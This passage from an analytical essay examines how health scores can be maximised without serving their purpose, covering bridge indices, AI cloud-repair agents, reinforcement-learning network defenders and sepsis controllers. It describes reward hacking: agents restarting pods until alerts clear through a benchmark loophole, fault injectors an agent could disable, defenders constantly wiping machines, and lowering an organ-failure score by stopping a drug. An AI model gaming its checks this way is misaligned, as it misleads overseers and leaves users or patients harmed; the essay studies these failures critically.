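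Sobanjo and Thompson also considered long-term costs, vulnerability to hazards and expert opinion, and used engineering judgement to settle the final list. In *Bridge Health Index*, Inkoom, Sobanjo and colleagues (2017) examined several of these weights using historical inspection data. They also studied amplification, which gives an element more weight when it is in bad condition. Jiang and Rens had proposed this for bridges in Denver after finding that the index did not match the damage they observed. Amplification is promising because a part gains influence as it approaches failure, but the increase may need to be large. On the Wisconsin bridge, the failed columns' weight would have to rise about twelvefold before replacing them raised the index more than repairing the deck did.

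Changing the condition-state weights can make the problem better or worse. Sobanjo and Thompson compare the standard scale with a pessimistic one that gives fair condition a weight of only 0.5. The pessimistic scale lowers the scores of worn bridges, but restoring an element from fair to good then recovers half of its value, compared with a third on the standard scale. A planner that maximised the index would therefore have more reason to spend money on light wear. They suggest weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, with which the score falls most when an element drops from poor to severe.

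Another approach is to estimate each element's importance from data. *Determination of Bridge Elements' Weights Using the Random Forest Algorithm* does this with 104,699 bridge records from Delaware and four nearby states. It uses a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and judges each element's importance to the bridge's overall condition by how much it contributes to the model's predictions. The paper found that an element's weight varies with its relevance to structural performance, whereas cost-based weights imply that it is constant.

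This supports the objection to using cost as a stand-in for importance, although it doesn't show that the two are unrelated. The method is also weak on rare failures. If a connection is almost always in good condition, its state will explain little of the difference in bridges' ratings, even though its failure could bring down a span.

Some countries avoid the average. Chase and colleagues describe a German index that gives the whole bridge roughly the rating of its worst group of components, with small adjustments for the extent of the damage, so a new deck could not offset a failed column. However, they note that such an index doesn't show how far deterioration has spread, which agencies need to know when they plan maintenance. Finland's repair index is a compromise that counts the worst defect in full and, by default, the others at 20%.

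### Asset value across a network

The best defence of the Bridge Health Index is that its designers meant it to measure asset value. *Bridge Management for the 21st Century* (2000) presents it as a way to determine how much of that value remains, based on inspections. Caltrans (2015) estimated that replacing the 13,000 bridges on California's state highways would cost $57 billion. An agency with that much property needs to know whether its spending is keeping up with decay, and replacement cost is a sensible weight because a worn deck is a larger loss of value than a worn pin. The U.S. Department of Transportation also cautions that the index "does not attempt to measure the functional adequacy of a bridge", meaning how well the bridge serves its traffic.

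This defence works for a report on the whole network, but agencies have also used the index to choose repairs. Adams and Kang report that Caltrans itself suggested using it to allocate resources and evaluate districts' maintenance work. Chase and colleagues say the most important use of such indices is to find the bridges that most urgently need repair. A measure of asset value can miss those bridges if the part in danger is cheap to replace.

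Federal targets proposed in 2015 don't average the condition of a bridge's parts, but they do let one bridge offset another. As Sobanjo and Thompson explain, the worst condition rating decides whether a bridge counts as good, fair or poor, and each state then reports the percentage of its deck area in good and in poor condition. A failing column would be enough to make a bridge poor, but if the bridge were small, a state could improve its percentage more by repairing a larger one.

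## Cloud repair agents that act until the alerts clear

Software that looks after an online service can act on a health score within minutes, check the score and act again, whereas a highway agency has months to question the repairs that a bridge index favours. Companies have begun to give this job to agents, programs in which a language model reads measurements, chooses commands and runs them. An agent that works until the alerts clear may stop after a repair that clears them but leaves the service broken.

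The evidence for this behaviour comes from benchmarks and an invented example. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of cloud reliability research, lists four agents reportedly used in production, one of which assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in a year. But each report comes from the operator that built the agent, and no outside group has replicated the results.

### Alerts, agreements and restarts

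A large online service is made up of many small programs that send each other requests. Kubernetes, the standard platform for running them, puts each program in one or more units called pods, which it can start, stop and replace. Monitoring software raises an alert when a measurement crosses a limit. For example, *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines 44 alert rules for three test applications. One rule raises an alert if more than 10% of requests to the application fail for a minute, and another if a pod is not ready for two minutes.

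The operator may also have a service-level agreement, which promises customers, for example, that pages will load within two seconds. Alerts often fire before service falls below the promised level, so a service can have several active alerts while its customers notice nothing.

When a service fails, engineers first try to stop the failure from affecting users and usually look for the cause later. They may reverse a recent change, move work to another machine or restart the failed program. A restart is quick and requires no diagnosis. It is also an obvious choice for a repair that addresses only the alert, because it can clear the alert for a while even if the cause remains.

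### The no-regression rule

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a system of four agents that repairs cloud services without human help. One agent detects failures, one diagnoses them, one carries out repairs and one undoes repairs that fail. Chen and colleagues regard the risk that an agent will make things worse as a main barrier to using agents on live systems. To limit it, they define the severity of a failure as

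μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

Here A is the number of alerts, V the number of violations of service-level agreements and L the number of unhealthy nodes (the machines that run the pods). All three weights are positive. A lower μ means a healthier system. If the whole system is unavailable, μ is infinite.

The repair agent then handles each plan in three steps:

1. It records the state of the system, including μ, as a checkpoint.
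2. It runs the plan, which may contain up to 20 commands. No other agent may change the system in the meantime.
3. If the system has not crashed and μ is no higher than at the checkpoint, it keeps the changes. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state.

Chen and colleagues call this transactional no-regression. The agent keeps a plan only if μ ends at or below its previous value, and undoing a plan returns μ to that value. So between plans, μ cannot exceed its level when the agents first detected the failure.

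The rule allows things to get worse partway through a plan. In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a node raises μ from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, and the agent keeps the result. In another, the agent installs a faulty version of a program, and μ climbs from 15 to 24 and then 30. The undo agent then brings μ back to 15.

The guarantee depends on the undo being exact. STRATUS records its changes and reverses them in order. It blocks some destructive commands and makes others reversible, such as by moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo remains a practical challenge, especially when a command affects something outside the platform. Undoing a plan also doesn't make up for the time customers spent with a broken service. Chen and colleagues write that an undone plan leaves no externally visible trace, but this refers to what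 the other agents observe between plans. Customers might well have noticed the plan's effects while μ was 30.

### A lower severity with a worse service

Because μ is a weighted sum, an improvement in one term can offset a decline in another. Suppose an online shop gives alerts a weight of 1, violations 3 and unhealthy nodes 2. A cache that stores product pages keeps crashing and causes four of the shop's six alerts, but pages still load within the two seconds promised in the service agreement. The agent switches the cache off. Its four alerts clear, but pages now take three seconds to load, which violates the agreement.

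| State of the shop | Alerts | Violations | Unhealthy nodes | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache keeps crashing | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Cache switched off | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Cache switched back on | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The agent keeps the change because μ has fallen from 6 to 5, although pages now load more slowly for customers. The next plan starts from a checkpoint of 5, so if the agent switches the cache back on, μ returns to 6 and the rule requires it to undo the repair. The pages would stay slow until the agent found a plan that restored the cache and also cleared at least one alert.

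A weight above 4 for violations would have prevented this, but the weight needed depends on what else is broken, as with the survey craft's transmitter. The same failure could also be counted twice. Two of the alert rules in *SRE-Marathon* are set at 10% and 50%, so a page that fails for 60% of requests would meet both.

A total outage is the only loss that no number of cleared alerts can offset, because μ is infinite only when the system is completely unavailable. A shop that failed to answer 98% of its requests would still have a finite μ.

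### Restarts that solved the benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, in which agents repair faults in a running system. *RIVA* (2026), which also uses AIOpsLab, describes it as an open-source framework from Microsoft Research that deploys a cloud application, injects faults and generates user traffic. STRATUS got its best results with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now two years old.

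STRATUS solved 9 of the 13 repair problems on AIOpsLab and 9 of the 18 on ITBench. With the same model, the agents supplied with the benchmarks solved 46.2% and 9.2%. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered:

| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| Undo failed repairs, then retry | 69.2% | 50% |
| Retry without undoing | 23.1% | 50% |
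| No retry | 15.4% | 11.1% |

On the 13 AIOpsLab problems, STRATUS's first plan worked in only two. It solved three when it retried on top of failed repairs, and nine when it undid each failed repair before retrying. The sample is small, but a difference of six is hard to dismiss. Chen and colleagues also inspected the nine successes and found that STRATUS had dealt with the causes or triggering conditions of the failures. These results support undoing failed repairs, but they don't show whether μ is a good guide to which repairs to keep, because the comparison did not vary the weights.

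Undoing made no difference on ITBench, apparently because restarting pods was enough for eight of STRATUS's nine successes. STRATUS tended to restart failing pods one by one until the problem went away. In those eight problems, the injected fault did not persist after the restarts because the fault injector could not recognise the replacement pods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the strategy may not work in reality, especially for persistent faults such as wrong settings or defective hardware. ITBench also judges a repair mainly by whether immediate alerts are absent, so it was unlikely to catch a fault that might return later.

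STRATUS's repairs did remove the faults from these services, but only because of how the benchmark had injected them. In a real system with a wrong setting, a new pod would start with the same setting and probably fail in the same way.

There is also no evidence that the agent had learned to exploit the benchmark. It used ordinary commercial and open language models, which Chen and colleagues had not trained further for this task. But retrying until a test passes can favour narrow repairs even if the agent has no bias towards them. STRATUS may retry nine times, for a total of ten attempts. If a test wrongly passes 5% of useless repairs, ten independent useless attempts have about a 40% chance of producing at least one pass.

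Chen and colleagues argue that undoing repairs would still matter over time on systems like those in ITBench, because side effects that trigger no alert could otherwise accumulate. The no-regression rule only partly protects against this, because if a plan clears an alert but damages something that μ does not count, the agent keeps the whole plan.

### Three recovery checks

STRATUS counts a fault as repaired and stops working only when three automatic recovery checks all pass, even if μ has already fallen. The first tests whether the alert that reported the failure has cleared. The second sends user requests and looks for error codes in the replies, and the third tests whether components such as pods are running normally. Chen and colleagues call each check weak on its own because it covers only part of the system's health.

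An AIOpsLab problem shows why this helps. One program in an application was set to run the wrong executable file. Its pod started normally, and all the pods in the application appeared healthy. In its first round of checks, STRATUS sent 117 requests in ten seconds, and 115 of them failed. It went back to work and found and corrected the wrong file, and all 120 requests in the second round succeeded. An agent that checked only the pods would have stopped while users still could not use the service.

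This recorded benchmark run is probably the clearest case so far of a system that fails its purpose while all its parts are nominal. The combined checks also succeeded in this run.

Switching off the online shop's cache could still pass these checks. It clears the alert that prompted the repair, and the remaining pods are healthy. A page that takes three seconds to load still returns a success code, so it would pass the user-request check as Chen and colleagues describe it. The shop would need a check that measures loading time against the agreement.

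### SREGym and its stricter repairs

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 90 problems, designed partly to close the restart loophole. It discusses the loophole under reward hacking, which means gaining reward without serving the purpose the reward is supposed to express. Its figure of 8 in 18 ITBench problems comes from the STRATUS paper, which shares several authors with *SREGym*, so the two papers count as one finding.

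SREGym counts a repair only if the injected fault is gone and the system is healthy again. Its recovery checks use the success rate of user requests and the state of the pods rather than alerts. SREGym also hides the software that injects the faults, which in AIOpsLab and ITBench runs in pods that an agent could find and disable.

With newer models, agents did fairly well under these rules. In Clark and colleagues' tests without unrelated disturbances, STRATUS repaired 78.5% of the failures with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 40.4% with Kimi K2.5. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, repaired 75.6% with Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex repaired 63.7% with GPT-5.4. Thirty-four of the problems came from the older benchmarks, and STRATUS with Sonnet repaired 83.3% of those, so it evidently could do well without the loophole. On 13 problems with kinds of failure unique to SREGym, it repaired 59.0%.

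Agents often repaired failures that they had misunderstood. STRATUS with Sonnet repaired 89.2% of the failures it diagnosed correctly and 61.5% of those it diagnosed incorrectly. Some agents matched a familiar symptom to a known remedy, while others revised their diagnosis when the failure persisted. These repairs are real, because the checks confirm that the fault is gone, so a wrong diagnosis does not necessarily make a repair narrow.

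One SREGym problem closely resembles the survey craft with the dead transmitter. A scheduling error stops a monitoring program from starting, which users never notice, while a wrong network port makes their requests fail. The agent has to recognise that the port matters more. A score that counted broken components would treat the two faults as equal. Clark and colleagues found that agents facing several faults at once tended to reach partial conclusions, and that agents facing unrelated disturbances treated the first plausible anomaly as the failure to fix. Either habit could lead an agent to repair the wrong thing first, but both look more like poor judgement than an attempt to raise a score.

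### Agents that reach the right service and fail to fix it

Tian and colleagues found much weaker results in a more demanding test. The SRE-Marathon benchmark injects about 60 faults into a running application over an hour, with an average of about six active at once. Each lasts 4 to 12 minutes before the benchmark removes it. Nobody tells the agent that something has broken. Every two minutes it receives the alert history and has 110 seconds to work out what is wrong and act.

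Tian and colleagues tested a set of scripted rules and nine methods based on language models, each with Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. Most methods aimed over half of their actions at a service that was faulty at the time, but usually chose a remedy that did not fix it. With Kimi K2.5, the ReAct agent took 46 actions, 44 of them on faults that were never repaired.

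This is incompetence and shouldn't count as evidence of score-chasing. If an agent were chasing a score, the score should improve while the service stayed broken. Here the symptoms usually remained, so the agents improved neither the score nor the service. In one run, Claude Code identified the affected service but tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the safety controls rejected. It reached the correct remedy, returning the service to its previous version, only two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, which was too late to count. Still, the agent was looking for the right repair.

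ReAct repaired a much larger share of faults in lighter tests. It repaired 50% when it faced five faults that stayed active until the end of the run, 18.3% when it faced ten, and 0.6% in the full test. The runs also differed in other ways, such as how long the faults lasted, so Tian and colleagues don't attribute the whole drop to the number of faults. They also note that neither model was the most capable available.

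A score-chasing agent could exploit a weakness in the benchmark's own scoring. For each fault, an agent earns a third of the credit for grouping the alerts correctly, a third for naming the faulty service and the cause, and a third for repairing the fault. It must earn these in order, so it cannot skip the diagnosis, but it could score 66.7 out of 100 without repairing anything. The best method scored 41.3. The agent ORBIT, which never carried out a repair, scored about 26 with either model.

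This does little harm on a leaderboard, because Tian and colleagues publish the repair rate beside the total. But they suggest that their metrics could also be used as objectives for training agents. Training on the total alone would reward an agent for writing good incident reports even if the service stayed broken.

The total also excludes the effect on users, which Tian and colleagues measure separately by comparing the number of failed or slow requests with the number in a run where no agent intervened. The scripted rules had the second-highest score, 33.5, but users had 11% more failed or slow requests than with no agent. The rules may not have caused this increase. ORBIT repaired nothing, yet its figures were 1% and 7% below those of the run without an agent, so differences of this size may well be noise.

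Researchers could distinguish incompetence from score-chasing by giving the same agent the same faults under two recovery checks, one based on alerts and the other on user requests. If the agent stopped after a restart under the first check but went on to find the cause under the second, the alert-based check would explain the narrow repair. If it failed to find the cause under both, incompetence would explain the failure.

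### When a restart is the right repair

Engineers have good reasons to use restarts, despite their poor reputation in these benchmarks. An online service exists to serve its users, and a restart that permanently recovers a program from a bad state lets the service do that again. Chen and colleagues list rebooting among the legitimate ways to deal with a failure before anyone knows its cause. In SREGym, commands that restart programs made up 29% to 40% of the changes made by Claude Code and Codex.

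Some failures cannot end without a restart. The problems set by Clark and colleagues include metastable failures, in which a temporary disturbance pushes a system into an overload that then sustains itself. In one problem, programs wait only 50 milliseconds for a reply and then retry up to 30 times. A brief shortage of processing power makes requests time out, and the retries create so much traffic that new requests keep timing out after the shortage ends. To repair a failure like this, the agent has to correct the settings, lift the resource limit that made the system vulnerable, and restart the application to clear the accumulated work. In a related problem, an agent blamed a network delay that did not exist and failed to restart the affected programs.

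A restart is a narrow repair when it removes a symptom that the fault soon brings back. Tian and colleagues test for this by giving an agent credit for a repair only if the symptom stays away until the benchmark removes the fault. This rule is sensible, but faults in the main test last at most 12 minutes, so it is a weak test for slower ones. If a program gradually runs out of memory but might work for six hours after each restart, restarting it would presumably earn credit.

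That restart may be good enough if someone also looks for the leak. If it takes 30 seconds every six hours, the service is down about 0.14% of the time, which many operators would accept in the meantime. But if the agent marks the fault as repaired and nobody looks, the restarts may continue indefinitely. Each restart also clears the program's memory, which might destroy evidence of the cause.

Frequent restarts can prevent an alert from firing. If a pod fails a minute after each start and an agent restarts it every 90 seconds, the pod is down for at least a third of the time. But a rule that fires only after a pod has been unready for two minutes in a row would not fire. A check on user requests would probably reveal the problem if it ran for longer than one restart cycle.

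An operator could let an agent restart programs freely but require a person to close the incident, or let the agent close it only after the service has stayed healthy for a set period. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of such agents, proposes more generally that an agent should gain a level of authority only when tests at that level show that services recover and side effects are acceptable. Under that condition, the eight ITBench restarts would be weak grounds for letting an agent repair live services alone, because they do not show that it can deal with a fault that survives a restart.

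## Network defenders scored by the share of uncompromised machines

An intruder on a computer network is harder to deal with than a crashed program, because it can spread to other machines while a repair is under way. Researchers are training controllers to respond at the speed of such attacks. The simplest health index is the share of uncompromised machines, meaning those the attacker doesn't control. This index gives a spare laptop the same weight as a server that a whole company depends on. The evidence on how defenders behave under such scores comes from simulations and expert advice, not from incidents on working networks.

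### How simulated network defence works

Most of these defenders are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Errors on a live network would be expensive, so they are trained in simulators. *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) reports that at least 32 such simulators exist.

A simulated attacker typically starts from one machine and tries to take over others. At each step, the defender receives partial information about the network, chooses one action, and then receives a reward. It might monitor the network for signs of intrusion, wipe a machine and restore it to its original state, or isolate a machine by cutting its connections. Some simulators also let it plant decoys that waste the attacker's time.

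Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, used the plainest reward of this kind. They trained defenders in Yawning Titan, a deliberately abstract simulator, and rewarded them at each step with

R = (N − C) / N

where N is the number of machines and C the number compromised. A run lasts 100 steps, so a perfect defender earns 100 points. The defender can restore a machine or make it harder to attack, and neither action costs anything.

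Weighting all machines equally was reasonable in this study, which tested whether a defender trained on some networks could protect others. Apart from the attacker's entry point, the machines were interchangeable. An earlier study had deducted 100 points for losing a high-value machine, which would cancel a perfect score over 100 steps. Symes Thompson and colleagues dropped the penalty because their networks had no such machines.

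A higher score can accompany more compromised machines when networks differ in size. Defenders averaged 93.8 points on networks of ten machines and 96.2 on networks of twenty, but the larger networks had slightly more compromised machines at a time, about 0.75 compared with 0.62. Their score was still higher because each machine counts for less in a larger network.

### Three critical machines out of sixteen

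Suppose a company has 16 machines, three of which are critical: one checks passwords, one holds the customer database and one runs the website. If an attacker takes only those three, the share of uncompromised machines is 13/16, or 81%, although the company can no longer do business. Losing four laptops instead would lower the score to 75%, even though the company would be much less affected.

Suppose the attacker holds the three servers and three laptops, and the defender has time to restore three machines. Restoring any three brings the index to 81%, but only one of the 20 possible choices recovers all three servers. If a server takes longer to restore than a laptop, a defender that maximises the index has a reason to start with the laptops, as the survey craft's controller did with its minor parts.

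A defender trained to maximise its total reward over many steps would learn to prioritise machines from which the attacker can reach many others. This might protect the password server, but it would not help a database server at the edge of the network.

The index also doesn't measure whether anyone can use the machines. If isolating machines carried no penalty, the defender could cut all 16 off from one another. An attacker with a single way in could never hold more than one machine, so the index would stay at about 94% or above even though the network no longer worked.

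Yawning Titan's default reward discourages isolating machines by deducting ten points each time, compared with one for restoring a machine. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) list the reward's main terms in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* and call their values arbitrary. The reward also deducts a point for each compromised machine, but only once the attacker holds more than 30% of the network. An attacker could therefore hold all three critical servers, 19% of the company's machines, without triggering that penalty, and the defender would earn half a point per step for doing nothing. The full reward has further terms that might change this result.

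### The CAGE 2 reward

CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition built on a simulator called CybORG, uses a more elaborate reward. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes its network, which supports a factory and has a section for ordinary users, a section of servers that support them, and an operational section containing the server that the factory needs to function. The attacker begins with one user machine that the defender can never take back. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that this is meant to prevent "trivial defence strategies", presumably such as wiping the attacker's only foothold at the start.

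The reward at each step is

R = −0.1(h − 1) − s − r − 10d

Here h is the number of ordinary machines under the attacker's full control, and s is the number of servers under its full control. Subtracting 1 leaves out the attacker's permanent foothold. The defender also loses one point if it restores a machine (r = 1) and ten if the attacker disrupts the operational server (d = 1). The best possible score is zero.

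This scoring is a clear improvement on the plain share because it penalises a lost server ten times as heavily as a lost laptop. Somebody also had to choose the relative sizes of the penalties. Restoring a machine carries the same penalty as leaving a laptop in the attacker's hands for ten steps, so with five steps left in a run, the defender has no reason to restore a laptop unless the attacker could use it to reach something more valuable.

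The defender loses one point for restoring any machine, though wiping a server would probably inconvenience more people than wiping a laptop. *Learning Cyber Defence Tactics from Scratch with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a simulation in which the penalty for restoring a machine rises with its importance. This accounts better for disruption, but it also makes the defender less likely to restore the most important machines, unless the penalty for losing them also rises.

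Bates and colleagues tested how much the choice of reward matters. They trained defenders in a faster version of CAGE 2 and counted what the attacker achieved in an average run of 100 steps:

| Reward used in training | Disruptions of the operational server | Privileged access to that server | Privileged access to support servers | Privileged access to user machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CAGE 2 reward | 0.03 | 8.12 | 21.80 | 4.20 |
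| +1 if the network is clean and the attacker confined to the user section | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.31 | 20.64 |
| −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server | 4.93 | 11.55 | 2.25 | 1.07 |

With the standard reward, the attacker often gained control of important servers but caused only three factory disruptions per hundred runs. With the reward for a clean network, there were 28. Bates and colleagues describe this as slightly elevated and consider the clean-network reward better aligned with security goals. The clean-network reward is much better if the network's purpose is to keep secrets, but worse if its purpose is to keep a factory running.

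Rewarding the purpose alone may not solve the problem. The defender in the last row was penalised only for disruptions of the operational server, and it allowed far more of them than either of the others. Bates and colleagues explain that such a penalty becomes rarer as the defender improves, so it has less to learn from.

### A perfect score from constant restoring

The closest measured case of a defender resetting machines to keep its score high also comes from Bates and colleagues, this time in Yawning Titan. The defender earned a point for every step that ended with no compromised machine. The attacker moved first in each step and attacked 90% of the time, and its attacks always succeeded. The defender learned to restore a machine in all 100 steps and scored 100 out of 100, even though the attacker compromised an average of 0.9 machines per step before the defender acted.

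The perfect score did not reflect those brief compromises, but the defender had not found a way to cheat. Bates and colleagues calculated that 0.9 was the lowest possible value under these rules. When the defender could move first and plant decoys, it used decoys in 99% of steps and hardly restored anything.

The simulation could not measure the disruption caused by these restores because it contained no users whose work a restore might interrupt. About ten steps in each run had no attack, so roughly ten of the restores must have wiped a clean machine. The reward gave the defender no reason to restore less often. On a real network, a machine wiped at every step would be useless to its owner.

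Penalising restores did not fully solve this problem. Bates and colleagues compared a reward that deducted one point per compromised machine with one that also deducted points for actions, including half a point for each restore. When the attacker moved first, the added penalties reduced restores from 88 to 81 per run, but the average number of compromised machines rose from 4.1 to 5.7.

Without penalties for actions, the reward deducts one point per compromised machine, so on a network of fixed size it ranks defenders exactly as the uncompromised share, R, does. Across all network sizes and orders of play, defenders trained on this reward left an average of 6.3 machines compromised, compared with 2.7 for those rewarded only when the network was clean. This looks like a failure of learning rather than a fault in the objective, because a defender that fully maximised the share would also minimise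 the number of compromised machines.

Rewarding a defender only when the whole network is clean can leave more machines compromised than penalising it for each compromised machine. In the 2025 study, Bates and colleagues made the attacker move last and removed the decoys, so the network could be clean only when the attacker happened to rest. In a 50-machine network, the attacker held an average of 12.7 machines against the defender trained with the clean-network reward and 8.3 against the one penalised per machine.

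### What specialists warn about

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) sets out guidance from an online meeting in November 2025, where 25 specialists from universities, companies and government discussed how to build better simulators. It describes the usual goal of network defence as keeping a system running for its users while its machines remain uncompromised. The share of uncompromised machines measures the second part of this goal, but not whether the system keeps running for its users.

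They warn that a defender trained without simulated ordinary users may learn to defend the network successfully but "significantly disrupt normal traffic". They also warn that treating different events as equivalent in the reward, such as restoring a user's machine and restoring an operational server, could lead to reward hacking. They recommend simulating realistic user activity and basing rewards directly on the defensive goal. They also want researchers to check which machines attackers reach and how the defender behaves, since the average reward measures only how well the defender has maximised it.

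Hicks and colleagues add that real defensive actions take from seconds to many minutes and can overlap, but simulators usually give each action a single time step. Such a simulator cannot show whether a defender would favour quick repairs.

This is informed opinion, not a measurement, and it is not independent of the experiments above. The guidance bases its advice to keep rewards simple on studies by Hicks, Bates and Mavroudis, two of whom helped write it. No published simulation appears to have recorded a defender isolating machines, or resetting them at its users' expense, to keep its score high. Bates and colleagues left isolation out of their Yawning Titan experiments. Researchers could measure the risk by adding simulated users, letting the defender isolate machines without penalty, and counting how many user requests fail as the index rises.

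### Critical servers left out of the reward

Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed test of a remedy in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*. They used a modified CAGE 2 network of 16 machines, three of them critical (a password server, a database server and a web server). They also built networks of 31, 46 and 61 machines, with six, nine and twelve critical servers respectively.

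The critical servers were deliberately left out of the reward, so the defender lost no points when the attacker damaged them. This is more extreme than scoring by the share of uncompromised machines, which gives those servers too little weight but not zero. It resembles the omission theorists assume when they study a controller that optimises only part of a purpose.

On a network of 16 machines, a defender trained on this reward scored −588, far better than the −3,199 of a program that only watched the network. But damage to the critical servers was the same under both, at 0.61 on a scale where lower is better. The experiment was designed to produce this gap between reward and damage, so it tests a remedy and does not show how often the problem arises.

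The remedy leaves the trained defender as it is and mixes in a second policy at run time. A policy here is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The combined policy is

π(a) = (1 − α) π_trained(a) + α π_protect(a)

The protective policy favours actions that immediately help the critical servers, such as restoring one that the attacker has compromised. A number α, between 0 and 1, sets the policy's influence. If the trained defender gives an action a 2% chance and the protective policy gives it 40%, then α = 0.5 makes the chance 21%. An operator can change α during an attack without retraining.

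Mujtaba and colleagues also tried an adaptive switch, which sets α to 1 when it detects damage to a critical server and to 0 otherwise. They compared both methods with reward shaping, here retraining the defender with a bonus for protective actions. The table shows the results for protecting all the critical servers from an attacker that wandered the network looking for them.

| Defender | Score, 16 machines | Damage, 16 machines | Score, 61 machines | Damage, 61 machines |
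|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only watches | −3,199 | 0.61 | −9,248 | 0.63 |
| Trained, no remedy | −588 | 0.61 | −2,358 | 0.61 |
| Equal mix (α = 0.5) | −1,947 | 0.15 | −17,833 | 0.14 |
| Protective policy alone (α = 1) | −5,492 | 0.09 | −47,764 | 0.08 |
| Adaptive switch | −1,842 | 0.08 | −17,074 | 0.08 |
| Largest training bonus | −1,146 | 0.01 | −2,938 | 0.61 |

Reward shaping worked best on the small network, where it nearly eliminated damage to the critical servers and kept a better score than any of the run-time methods. On the network of 61 machines, it did not reduce this damage. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that the bonus became too rare or too diluted as the number of possible actions grew from 178 to 673, but they did not test this explanation. A larger bonus or longer training might have helped. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023), an earlier study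 of the original CAGE setting, found that shaping could improve or reduce performance depending on the technique and the size of the rewards.

The adaptive switch kept protecting the critical servers on the large network, but its score of −17,074 was almost twice as bad as that of the program that only monitored. In this case, it is hard to accept Mujtaba and colleagues' description of the switch as a balanced and practical solution.

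Other cases support them better. Against an attacker that knew the 61-machine network and headed directly for the critical servers, the switch reduced damage from 0.69 to 0.14, and the score fell only from −1,015 to −1,318. When the attacker ignored the critical servers, the switch did not lower the score. The size of the drop seems to depend heavily on how the attacker behaves, which an operator cannot know in advance.

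The study's main measure, an alignment score, also needs careful interpretation because it measures how often the defender chose an action that suited the stated goal, not whether the action worked. With integrity (preventing unauthorised changes to data) as the goal, the protective policy alone scored a perfect 1.00 on the 61-machine network, but total damage was 0.61, the same as with no remedy. The policy may still have reduced damage to integrity itself, which counts for only a fifth of the total. With confidentiality as the goal, reward shaping scored just 0.06 on that network, yet damage fell to 0.35, close to the adaptive switch's 0.32.

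The switch acts only after the attacker has damaged a critical server, so it always leaves at least a brief gap. It also needs a list of the servers to protect. A designer with that list could include them in the reward from the start, which worked better on 16 machines. Run-time mixing is more useful when priorities change after training, for example if a company moves its customer database to a previously unimportant server.

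## Sepsis treatment guided by an organ-failure score

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Researchers who train controllers to treat it reward them for the patient's survival, which is the purpose of treatment, but many also base part of the reward on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, a health index that doctors use to track organ failure. A controller can improve this score without helping the patient, for example by stopping a drug.

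The evidence comes from calculations on published reward functions, from past hospital records and from simulations. Researchers evaluated the controllers described here without using them to treat patients, so nobody has observed one harming a patient by optimising the score.

### The score and why researchers reward it

*Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score* traces SOFA to a 1994 meeting of European intensive care specialists in Versailles. The score gives 0 to 4 points each to the lungs, blood clotting, the liver, the circulation, the brain and the kidneys, with more points for worse function. A controller guided by SOFA tries to minimise the total, which runs from 0 to 24. Because the total is a plain sum, an improvement in one organ can offset a decline in another.

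The designers of the SOFA 2.0 score meant it to describe organ failure, not to predict death, according to Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*. It still predicts death fairly well. In a study of 222 patients in a Turkish intensive care unit, *Does SOFA-2 improve mortality prediction in sepsis?*, Deveci, Boran and colleagues (2026) found that each extra point on admission was associated with about 42% higher odds of dying in the unit. In a random pair of one patient who died and one who survived, the patient who died would have the higher score about 84% of the time.

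The score also suits reinforcement learning because it changes often. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained a controller on the records of 17,898 patients, of whom 2,315 died. They divided each record into four-hour windows. In each window the controller picks one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. A full record covers 72 hours, or 18 windows, but has only one outcome. If the controller learned from survival alone, it would be hard to determine which of the 18 decisions had mattered, whereas SOFA can change in every window.

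The reward for moving from one window to the next is

r = −0.025 × [SOFA unchanged and above 0] − 0.125 × ΔSOFA − 2 × tanh(ΔL)

The square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. ΔSOFA is the change in the score, and ΔL is the change in lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The function tanh converts any change to a value between −1 and 1, so lactate can change the reward by at most 2 per window. At the end, the controller receives +15 if the patient survives intensive care and −15 if not.

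### Stopping the drug

*Current Utility of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score* explains that the circulation component depends on blood pressure and vasopressor use. In the original table, a mean arterial pressure below 70 mm Hg scores 1 point if the patient is not on a vasopressor. Norepinephrine, the usual vasopressor, scores 3 points at doses up to 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and 4 points above that.

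Suppose a patient's pressure is only 60 despite a high dose, and a controller stops the drug:

| | Mean arterial pressure | Norepinephrine dose | Circulation points |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the drug | 60 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Drug stopped, pressure unchanged | 60 | 0 | 1 |
| Drug stopped, pressure falls | 50 | 0 | 1 |

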